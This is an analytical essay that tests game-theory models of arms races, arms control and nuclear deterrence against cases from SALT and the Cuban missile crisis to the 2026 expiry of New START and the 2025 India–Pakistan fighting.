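The single-round prisoner's dilemma fails to predict the level of cooperation in arms control. SALT II is the most telling case because it never had legal force. Both superpowers still broadly kept to its limits for years, with little to restrain them except the expectation that the other would respond to a breach.

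Some of these limits may have required little restraint. SALT I froze launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads over the following decade. Because the agreement left open the most attractive way to arm, it is poor evidence that either side resisted the temptation to do so. The INF Treaty is stronger evidence, since the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it.

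Responses to violations were milder than tit-for-tat requires. In 1983 American intelligence spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. Strict tit-for-tat would have had the United States commit a violation of its own, but American leaders behaved like the patient player above, who does better by not retaliating.

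The repeated game also can't explain why some rivals negotiate and others never try. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the Soviet-American competition, in which both sides pursued restraint often and for a long time, with a nineteenth-century naval competition between Britain and France that involved no arms diplomacy. Britain and France also expected to face each other for decades. Since both patterns can be equilibria of the same repeated game, the difference must come from something the model leaves out.

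A treaty does not prove that the parties were motivated by reciprocity. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the ABM Treaty's creators and supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time. Those who backed the treaty because it would constrain the Soviet Union more than the United States were not giving up an advantage in the hope that the Soviets would do the same.

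### Reciprocity and the perceptual dilemma

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman measured reciprocity directly from long records of dealings among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, with each event scored from hostile to friendly. Using the kind of test that researchers apply to arms spending, they found that the superpowers tended to respond in kind, although each was slow to change course.

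That is clearer evidence of interaction than most studies of military budgets have found. But the scores cover diplomatic conduct in general, which a government can change in a day, whereas a missile programme takes years. Two frightened states also answer each other in kind as they drive each other towards war, so the finding doesn't show that either side was using reciprocity to build cooperation.

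If both superpowers were already arming, tit-for-tat could have kept the race going, since each would keep copying the other's arming. There was a way out if, as in the perceptual dilemma Plous described, each superpower really wanted mutual disarmament and had only misread the other. One side could then have changed the other's mind by taking a step that a state that wanted to be the only one armed would not take.

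Mikhail Gorbachev took several unilateral steps. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviets resumed in 1987. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by half a million troops, without waiting for a Western concession. NATO did not match the cut at once, but within two years the two alliances had signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and neither side asked for inspections.

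On Plous's account, steps that are hard to reverse should change more minds than steps that are easy to reverse, and they seem to have done so. The Soviets could end a test moratorium at any time, and eventually did, while disbanding divisions is slow to reverse and easy to observe. But the Soviet economy was failing, and Gorbachev needed to cut military spending whatever the Americans thought. American leaders may have concluded that the Soviet Union was weaker, rather than that they had misread what it wanted. Either conclusion would have made them more willing to sign an arms control agreement.

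The 1991 pledges also left a dispute over tactical nuclear weapons. In February 2026, an American under secretary of state called Russia's larger stock of them an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and expanded its own secret programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and, with its military counterparts, employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty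 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but did not grasp the programme's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Both versions of the prisoner's dilemma predict this cheating. Equipment for growing dangerous microbes looks much like equipment for making vaccines, so satellites are little help in detecting violations. The programme's scale stayed hidden for about fifteen years. With a delay that long, tit-for-tat deters only governments that value next year's payoffs at 97 per cent or more of this year's, and few governments are that patient.

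American behaviour fits the prisoner's dilemma less well. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, and did not resume it. This early restraint suggests that American leaders saw little use for such weapons when they had nuclear ones, in which case they were not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Soviet motives are uncertain too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the United States had given up its biological weapons. If Soviet leaders thought the same, they saw themselves as matching a secret American programme, as they would in Plous's perceptual dilemma. The case therefore confirms the prediction that a state would cheat, but it doesn't show why the Soviet Union did.

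### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Governments have tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention to guard against secret cheating. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, partly because it feared the agreement would put its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a general theory around this kind of objection. They argue that a state can always prove it is not arming by giving inspectors enough access, so fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is so uncommon. But that access also reveals information that would help in an attack.

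In their model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. Without a deal, the first state arms in secret, and the second may respond with war or a build-up of its own. With a deal, the second state can use its own intelligence to check compliance, or the first state can let inspectors in.

An invented example shows the conditions. The stakes are worth 10 over time, and each state values next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's. In a conflict now, the monitoring state would get 7, the arming state would get 2, and the conflict would destroy the remaining 1. With a new weapon, the arming state would get 5 from a conflict instead of 2. Each year it tries to build the weapon, it gives up 0.1 and has a one-in-five chance of success.

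One year of cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 − 0.1, or 0.44. To discourage it, the monitoring state can offer a reward of up to 1, which is what the two states save by avoiding conflict. The arming state loses that reward if the monitoring state catches its programme before it succeeds. It also loses the reward if the programme succeeds, because in the model a finished weapon can't stay hidden. If *t* is the chance of catching an unfinished programme in a given year, the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*). The loss outweighs the gain when *t* is at least 0.36. If the weapon added 4 instead of 3, *t* would have to be at least 0.61.

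If satellites and spies can manage that, no inspectors are needed. If they can't, inspections can raise *t* as far as necessary, but they may also raise the 7 that the monitoring state expects from a conflict. Once that number passes about 7.5, no division of the stakes satisfies both sides, because either the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned or the arming state would rather shut the inspectors out and build. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, a deal is always possible without this trade-off, however tempting it is to cheat. They show in an online appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

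The theory predicts agreements without inspections where rivals can already monitor each other well enough, agreements with inspections where inspectors would learn little else of military use, and no agreement otherwise. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. The British Admiralty thought it unnecessary to inspect for battleships, which took years to build and were almost impossible to hide. Aircraft were harder to monitor because factories could switch from civilian to military production. France insisted on inspections for any deal covering air or land forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would discover how depleted its stocks of war material were, and France might then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. Inspections were technically feasible, since Allied inspectors had monitored Germany's disarmament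 effectively after 1919.

During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile forces failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded once satellites had improved. In the first round of the INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but later realised that it could not accept such inspections by the Soviets. The second round produced a narrower scheme, in which a sensor at one production site would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

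Iraq provides the most direct evidence of motive. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The most bitter disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both hid weapons work and protected him. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging a coup. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

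Records of this kind are better evidence for a mechanism than a count of treaties would be. But Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was from the views of the officials who accepted or refused the deals, which weakens the evidence. In the INF case, the Soviet leadership decided during the second round of talks that its generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. A leader who wanted an agreement for other reasons would have been inclined to decide that anyway. The theory also explains little about why agreements end. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 even though its satellites had not got worse.

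### Races as tests of endurance

Hawks have long argued that in arms races, weakness invites a challenge and strength brings the other side to terms. Kydd (2000), in *Arms races and arms control*, noted that game theorists had paid this view less attention than the repeated prisoner's dilemma or the spiral of mutual fear, and built a model of it. In the model, states are unsure how well their rivals can bear the cost of racing, and they find out by racing. Agreement becomes possible once one side has seen that it can't keep up, and the terms should favour the side that could keep racing longer. This model can apply to the same treaty as Coe and Vaynman's, which concerns whether rivals can enforce a deal rather than who has to give way.

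According to Moran, German planners before 1914 judged that Britain could not afford to keep its naval lead. They planned a fleet of sixty battleships, and Britain would have needed ninety to stay safely ahead. But costs rose steeply, and in 1909 the German government fell after failing to pass the taxes for three new battleships a year. Britain announced eight that same year. By 1914 Britain had twenty battleships of the newest type and Germany had thirteen. The race showed which country could pay, but the two signed no naval agreement before the war.

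The INF Treaty fits Kydd's model better. NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983 and the Soviets walked out of the talks. Four years later they accepted terms under which they destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, though they also had more to destroy. Gorbachev's other concessions can also be read as those of a state that had run out of money. But analysts usually infer which side had more stamina from which side gave way. To test the model, they would need to measure stamina beforehand, for example from budgets and tax revenue.

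### After New START

The expiry of New START on 5 February 2026 provides a new test. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data. The limits still largely held. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes American government reports that found no large-scale Russian activity above them, though Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

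In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. Liang reports that six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The United States made no such promise. A State Department official pointed out that the country could deploy warheads from its reserve if the president gave the order. Asked about a rumoured informal understanding, another official said "I know of no such agreement", according to Liang, Kimball and Flatoff in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

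The United States and Russia could each have started deploying more weapons quickly. FAS estimates that the United States could load up to 800 stored weapons onto its bombers, hundreds of them within days or weeks. It could realistically add another 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and could also arm its bombers fairly quickly.

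Neither government has announced such an increase. In July, Russian state media reported that Russia's envoy in Geneva had accused Washington of wrecking the treaty and preparing to use its reserve warheads (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). But the envoy acknowledged that the Americans were not yet talking about directly increasing their warhead numbers. In November, Russia was still promising to match American restraint, according to Lewis (2026) in *The 700 Club*.

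Diplomacy has moved less. At their November summit in Shenzhen, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that it gave no timetable. The United States is not negotiating a new treaty with Russia or China, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

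So far this looks more like the repeated game than the single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would have started adding warheads as soon as they could. Russia's stated policy is close to tit-for-tat. But ten months is a short time, and inertia would produce the same result. Both countries had planned their new missiles and submarines around New START's limits, and the American programme is already late. The United States may also be losing interest in a larger strategic force for reasons of its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that would put more weight on tactical weapons and less on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, a goal that has long driven demands for more warheads.

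The models suggest two explanations for the American refusal to promise anything. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, Schneider (2026) argues that Russia had flouted the treaty for years, so extending it would have bound only the United States, which would be the "sucker" payoff in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump instead said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials want China included. That is closer to Kydd's model, in which a state that thinks it can outlast its rivals holds out for better terms. China is bargaining too. Trump told Fox News that China would stop building weapons if the United States cut 2,000.

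The episode is awkward for Coe and Vaynman's theory. Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, so a limit on launchers shouldn't need inspectors. Lewis proposes such a limit, a pledge by all three countries to stay at or below 700 deployed launchers each. By his count none would have to make cuts, since the latest figures are 659 for the United States, 540 for Russia and about 492 for China. The theory predicts a deal wherever unilateral monitoring is good enough, but the governments have not made one. A defender could say that the temptation is to cheat on warheads, which are much harder to count from space, or that the two countries' unspoken restraint already amounts to a deal. But if unspoken restraint counts as a deal, it is hard to say what would prove the theory wrong.

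An American increase would be more informative. If Russia then added warheads in proportion, that would support tit-for-tat. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate that Russia could instead sprint ahead once the United States began adding warheads. Outsiders might be slow to learn of either response, since the American and Russian figures in Lewis's count date from September 2022, when the two governments last exchanged them.

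## Nuclear threats and crisis bargaining

However many warheads the United States and Russia deploy after New START, each still relies on a threat to use them that may be irrational to carry out. During the Cold War, the United States promised to defend West Berlin, a Western enclave deep inside East Germany that its garrison could not have held for long. If Soviet troops had taken it, an American president would have had to choose between accepting the loss and starting a war that would probably destroy American cities. In the chicken payoffs used earlier, yielding alone is worth 1 and a collision is worth 0, so a rational player yields once the opponent has committed itself. An opponent who knows this can ignore the threat, which strategists call the credibility problem.

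### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling argued that instead of threatening to start a nuclear war, a government can take a step that might lead to one, such as putting troops or ships in the opponent's way. A clash between patrols or a misunderstood order could then start a war that neither government chose. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and the deliberate use of such a shared risk is known as brinkmanship.

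A small risk of nuclear war can decide which side yields in a dispute. Suppose winning is worth 20 to A and 10 to B, yielding is worth 0 to either side, and a nuclear war is worth −1,000 to both. The table shows each side's average payoff from standing firm at a given risk of war, if the opponent then yields.

| Risk of war | A stands firm | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| 1.5% | 4.7 | −5.2 |
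| 2.5% | −5.5 | −15.3 |
| 100% | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Neither side can credibly threaten certain war. But if A takes a step that carries a 1.5 per cent risk of war, B does better by yielding than by matching it, even though both consider war equally terrible. The model predicts that the side with more at stake will tend to prevail.

This assumes that B knows how much A cares. If each side instead expects the other to yield at any moment, both may keep going, because another step with a 0.5 per cent risk of war looks worthwhile and the risk from earlier steps has passed. After ten such steps, the total chance of war is about 5 per cent, more than twice what A would have accepted at the start. The brinkmanship model therefore predicts that some crises will end in disaster even when both sides reason correctly about each step.

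### Decades without a nuclear war

Deterrence theory's broadest prediction is that two states able to destroy each other will not fight a nuclear war. The prediction has held so far. No nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but the same record could have occurred whether the danger was low or much higher.

| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
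|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

The superpowers have never fought a nuclear war, which makes an annual risk of 5 per cent unlikely. But we can't tell from this record whether deterrence was very reliable or the superpowers ran a 1 per cent risk every year and were moderately lucky.

The absence of war between the superpowers does not show that deterrence kept the peace, because neither side may have wanted to attack. The political scientist John Mueller argued that the memory of the Second World War and satisfaction with the post-war order would have prevented another great war even without nuclear weapons. In *Explaining the Long Peace*, Zagare (2018) defends game theory as a way to understand the period but accepts that whether deterrence was relevant at all is still an open question.

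In the 1940s and 1950s, von Neumann thought nuclear war with the Soviet Union all but certain and favoured an American first strike. Critics have used this mistaken forecast against game theory, but O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, reports that von Neumann avoided game concepts when thinking about international affairs. No known model produced the forecast.

States without nuclear weapons have also been bolder than a simple version of deterrence theory predicts. Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980), in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, point to the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, and to China's attack on American forces in Korea in 1950. Defenders of the theory reply that it applies only when both sides have nuclear weapons. But this excludes the cases where nuclear threats should work best, since a state that can't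 retaliate should be easier to frighten than one that can.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. The game of chicken doesn't explain why the Soviet Union was the side that yielded, though for years the crisis seemed a clear example of the game. Kugler and colleagues ask why fear of nuclear war made the Soviets withdraw from Cuba but did not stop the Americans from pushing them to the brink of war.

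The Americans also made concessions in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession his officials hid for years. The outcome was closer to a compromise, which is not an equilibrium in single-round chicken. Anyone who used the public record to test which side had yielded was therefore relying on a false account of the outcome.

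Leaders also misunderstood the strategic situation they were in. American intelligence estimated that Cuba held about 10,000 Soviet troops, but there were more than 40,000. The Soviet force also had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that American planners did not know about when they prepared to invade. A model can include uncertainty about an opponent's resolve, but the modeller has to list the possibilities in advance, and American planners had barely considered that an invasion force might meet nuclear weapons on the beaches.

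The most dangerous events of the Cuban missile crisis came from people whom two-player models leave out. These models treat each government as a single decision-maker and do not include Cuba. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. The same day, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded Cuba.

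These events support Schelling's claim that a crisis can get out of control. They fit less well with the idea that leaders choose how much risk to run, because neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew how large the risk was. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the chance of war between one in three and one in two. By the reasoning in the example above, accepting a one-in-three risk makes sense only if winning is worth at least half as much as avoiding nuclear war. Either Kennedy did not mean the estimate seriously, or he was not weighing the risk in this way.

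Once the danger became clear, Kennedy and Khrushchev both tried to reduce it. Kennedy did not retaliate for the lost plane. Khrushchev later recalled taking the Soviet leadership to the Bolshoi Theatre to hide its anxiety, whereas a leader trying to exploit a shared fear would have shown it. Memoirs can be self-serving, but the secret deal over Turkey is firmer evidence that both men wanted to end the crisis without war.

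### Zagare's alternative to chicken

Chicken also does not easily explain decades of restraint, because mutual restraint is not one of its equilibria. Zagare points out that the game rewards whoever moves first, since the other side would then rather surrender than collide, which, taken literally, implies that a state should launch a surprise attack.

Schelling and other strategists closed this gap partly by suggesting that the victim of an attack might retaliate irrationally. Zagare objects that they assume leaders are rational when being deterred but irrational when deterring others, and that a theory that can switch between these assumptions can explain any behaviour. Zagare and Slantchev describe a related tension between the strategists' explanations of deterrence, which treated nuclear war as absurd, and their advice on winning crises, which treated it as a useful threat. Zagare's objection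 has less force against the threat that leaves something to chance, in which a leader rationally accepts a small risk that the crisis will escalate to nuclear war by accident.

Chicken's third equilibrium, in which both sides randomise, allows for some peace, but it has a strange property that Zagare takes from O'Neill. If collision becomes worse for one player, the other becomes more likely to concede, although one would expect the first player to become more cautious. If the value of a collision to A falls from 0 to −1 in the payoffs used earlier, A still stands firm two times in three, but B's rate drops from two in three to one in two.

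Zagare's alternative, developed with Marc Kilgour, changes both the payoffs and the order of play. Each state ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, with victory worth 4, the status quo 3, war 2 and defeat 1. Both decide simultaneously whether to attack, but if only one attacks, the other can retaliate. A state under attack prefers war to defeat, so its threat to retaliate is credible. Attacking would therefore lead to war, worth 2, while waiting preserves the status quo, worth 3, so both wait. Zagare shows that peace can also survive when each side is unsure whether the other would retaliate.

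The model has a second equilibrium in which both sides attack at once. If each expects the other to attack, neither can avoid war by waiting. Zagare argues that rational players would choose the peaceful equilibrium because both prefer it, but says the model shows that deterrence is possible, not that it is certain.

This account is more consistent than chicken, but it solves the credibility problem by assuming that leaders prefer nuclear war to defeat. That assumption is believable for an attack on a state's own cities, but much less so for an attack on West Berlin. Peace and war are both equilibria in this model, so the long peace is weak evidence for it too. Zagare accepts that several consistent models fit the Cold War and that we can choose between them only with evidence.

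### Counting successes and failures

When general deterrence works, there is no crisis to study, so researchers turned to crises in which a challenger had already threatened a third country and a defender had answered with a threat of its own. They call this extended immediate deterrence. *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett, 1984) tested a model of it on 54 cases from 1900 to 1980. Deterrence tended to succeed when the defender had close economic and political ties with the threatened country and when the local balance of forces favoured the defender. A formal alliance made no systematic difference.

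Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, cut Huth and Russett's revised list of 58 cases to ten, as described earlier. Both teams used nearly the same definition of deterrence but disagreed about what counts as evidence that a state meant to attack. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour such as threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted evidence of serious intent, since governments also move troops to impress other countries or their own public.

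| Crisis | Huth and Russett | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet pressure on Turkey, 1946 | Success | No planned attack, so nothing to deter |
| Berlin blockade, 1948 | Success | Failure, according to the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke |
| Syrian intervention in Jordan, 1970 | Success | Compellence, because Syria had already attacked |

Compellence is Schelling's word for making an opponent act, or stop something it is already doing, as opposed to deterring it from starting. Lebow and Stein reclassified several cases as compellence. Huth and Russett had counted Jordan as a success because the fighting caused fewer than about 200 deaths, their threshold for a failure.

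Huth and Russett (1990) replied in *Testing Deterrence Theory* that selecting only seriously motivated attackers suited Lebow and Stein's interest in how strong motives distort judgement but biased a test of whether deterrence works. They also pointed out that many cases lack the documents needed to prove intent. For the Turkish case, they cited British intelligence reports of Soviet troop movements.

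Both sides have a point. If troop movements alone count as evidence that a state meant to attack, a bluff can be recorded as a deterrence success. But requiring proof of intent excludes many of the challengers most likely to back down. Scholars also disagree about how to classify the Cuban missile crisis. Huth and Russett left it out because the United States was trying to stop a deployment, not an attack, while Lebow and Stein note that Moscow deployed the missiles partly to deter an American invasion.

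Huth and Russett also reported that their statistical models classified 78 per cent of outcomes correctly in 1984 and 84 per cent in 1988. Guessing "success" for all 58 cases in the 1988 study would have been right 59 per cent of the time. The 1988 model did better, but Huth and Russett tested it on the same cases they had used to fit it. A later article, *Practicing Coercion*, argues that Lebow and Stein's own data support deterrence theory more strongly than the data its defenders compiled.

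### Fearon's test of selection into crises

The selection effect described earlier is one reason the two counts could differ, and it also yields directional predictions. Fearon (1994) derived these in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* from a four-step model in which a challenger decides whether to threaten, the defender whether to respond, the challenger whether to act, and the defender whether to fight. Leaders who make a public threat and then back down suffer politically at home, which Fearon calls an audience cost. A challenger that expects resistance will therefore start a crisis only if it is highly motivated.

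Deterrence should therefore fail more often when signs of the defender's interest, such as an alliance, are visible before the crisis, and succeed more often when such signs emerge during it. The older theory doesn't distinguish between the two, and predicts that a stronger interest helps deterrence at every stage.

Fearon tested this on Huth and Russett's 58 cases. A good sign of interest should predict both that the defender will fight when its threat fails and that the threat is less likely to work. The table gives the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. The middle column covers only the 24 crises in which the threat failed.

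| Sign visible before the crisis | Defender fights | Threat succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance with the threatened country | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Threatened country is nearby | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Trade with the threatened country | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Arms supplied to the threatened country | −0.20 | 0.14 |

Three of the four signs reverse as Fearon predicted. The sign for trade does not, and in a fuller statistical model trade made success clearly more likely, which contradicts the theory. The correlations with success are also small enough to be due to chance. The alliance effect is larger and statistically significant in the fuller model, but that model has nine variables and only 58 cases. The alliance result was also not a new prediction, because Huth and Russett had noticed the pattern in 1984 and briefly suggested the same explanation.

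After 1945, threats by nuclear-armed defenders worked in 12 of 15 crises, while threats by other defenders worked in 2 of 9. Fearon finds at most two cases in which a nuclear threat could have persuaded a challenger to back off, so fear of the bomb seems to explain little of the difference. According to the theory, challengers avoided issues that were plainly vital to a nuclear power and tested it on less important ones, where a firm response gave them new information. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with the country it was protecting, compared with five of the nine others. Here selection explains both the success rate and the type of dispute, which the older theory does not.

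Minor powers that challenged a major power's interests also tended to retreat. The major power's threat worked in 18 of 20 such crises. Fearon argues that the challengers must have known before they started that they were weaker, so the balance of forces alone cannot explain why they backed down. Iraq, for example, threatened Kuwait in 1961, just after independence, when it was unclear whether Britain would still defend Kuwait.

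Another prediction was that threats would fail more often between states that had already faced each other in a crisis. They did, although the published counts add up to only 20 failures and the dataset has 24. Huth had interpreted a similar pattern as evidence about reputation, because threats seemed to do worse after a defender had bullied the challenger or given in to it. Fearon found no reliable difference in how well threats worked for defenders that had bullied, given in or reached a stalemate. The data give little support to the idea that a state must stand firm now to be believed later, though they can't show that reputation is unimportant.

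Later researchers tried to improve both the model and the cases. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, fitted a simple game to the same data and matched more than 96 per cent of the challengers' decisions. Alliances were again associated with deterrence failure. But their game starts after the challenger has made its threat, so they could not rule out selection effects. In *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, Vesna Danilovic described a new dataset she built for 1895–1985, which includes compromise as an outcome alongside success and failure.

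Testing the other half of Fearon's prediction, that alliances discourage challenges, requires data on peaceful years as well as crises. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that states were less likely to start disputes with countries whose allies had promised to defend them. That agrees with Fearon, but the effect of an alliance is hard to isolate because states also seek allies when they expect trouble. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) report that, according to existing scholarship, preventing a crisis and prevailing in one depend on different factors.

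### Bombing North Vietnam

The American bombing of North Vietnam is the best-known attempt to put ideas about coercion into practice. Operation Rolling Thunder ran from March 1965 to late 1968. President Johnson's government raised the pressure gradually, spared many targets at first and paused the bombing several times to invite negotiations. It hoped that fear of further escalation would persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the war in the South.

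This resembles Schelling's account of coercion, in which the threat of further damage has more influence than damage already done. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official who helped plan the campaign, was a friend of Schelling's from Harvard. His memo of March 1965 is direct evidence that he was thinking in terms of credibility, since in it he attributed 70 per cent of the American purpose to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor.

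The evidence that Schelling's theory caused the bombing campaign is much weaker. His main book on coercion, *Arms and Influence*, came out in 1966, after the bombing had started. In a 1983 history of the nuclear strategists, Fred Kaplan wrote that McNaughton had asked Schelling in 1964 what bombing could make North Vietnam do, and that they could not find a good answer. Schelling reportedly said that if bombing did not work within three weeks, it never would. Johnson had other reasons to go slowly, above all the fear that China would intervene as it had in Korea.

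The influence of formal game theory was smaller still. O'Neill calls it a myth that game theory shaped nuclear strategy and finds that Schelling's formal models were few and elementary. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, estimated that his centre's reports might fill twenty feet of shelf and that no more than five of their pages discussed game theory. Even the chicken matrix did not appear until 1965, in the work of Anatol Rapoport, a peace activist.

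Rolling Thunder did not achieve its aim. North Vietnam dispersed its industry, moved people out of the cities and sent more troops south. In 1966, scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that the bombing had not measurably affected North Vietnam's ability to support the war. Huth and Russett count the American threats of 1964–65 as a failure of deterrence, while Lebow and Stein count them as a failure of compellence.

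Defenders of the theory can say that it predicts this result once the payoffs are right. North Vietnam's leaders cared far more about uniting their country than the United States did about preventing it, so they would bear more pain. But that is useful only if someone can judge the stakes beforehand. Some people did in 1964, when a Pentagon war game with officials playing both sides suggested that bombing would not break North Vietnam's will. The theory implied that relative resolve would decide the contest but gave the Johnson government no way to measure it, and the government guessed wrong.

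### Limited wars between nuclear states

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that nuclear weapons could make small wars more likely. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can use limited force more safely. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox. It predicts fewer large wars between nuclear states and more small ones.

If nuclear war is unthinkable, a nuclear threat should not deter even a large conventional attack. The prediction therefore requires escalation to be likely enough to prevent a large war but unlikely enough to permit a small one. Without an independent estimate of how large a conflict must be before the risk of escalation deters it, any conflict that stays limited fits the prediction.

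India and Pakistan have provided the clearest cases since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The next year Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir, and about a thousand soldiers died in the fighting around Kargil. India drove the Pakistani troops back but kept its forces on its own side. In 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir, Indian aircraft struck a target inside Pakistan.

India went much further in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called militant camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Both countries then used aircraft, drones and missiles, and on 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A ceasefire followed the same day.

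The paradox predicts limited conflicts like these four days of fighting, which stopped short of a large war. But Pakistan had long hinted that it might use nuclear weapons early to stop an Indian attack, and this did not prevent strikes on its bases. The reason for the ceasefire is disputed. Donald Trump said that American mediation had averted a nuclear war, while India said that the two armies had settled it directly. The ceasefire supports deterrence theory if fear of escalation ended the fighting, but nuclear weapons may have mattered little if both governments had simply done enough to claim victory.

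The war in Ukraine is a different test because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned outsiders that interference would bring consequences they had never seen. NATO countries sent no combat troops, and Russia did not attack Ukraine's supply routes inside NATO territory. Both decisions fit mutual deterrence between Russia and NATO. Russia's use of its nuclear arsenal to shield a conventional invasion fits it too.

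Russian threats were much less effective at stopping smaller steps. Western governments supplied artillery, then tanks, then fighter aircraft, each after a debate about escalation. Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. In November the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. Russia responded by loosening its published conditions for nuclear use and firing a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to attack air bases and destroyed several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Russia's doctrine had for years listed attacks on sites essential to its nuclear response as possible grounds for nuclear use, but Russia replied with conventional missiles and drones.

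Schelling's model can account for this sequence, since each step added only a little risk and Ukraine had far more at stake in each than Russia did. The model also implies that the steps were dangerous. Bob Woodward later reported that in autumn 2022 American intelligence had put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's army in Kherson faced collapse. Russia withdrew that army in good order, so the estimate was never tested.

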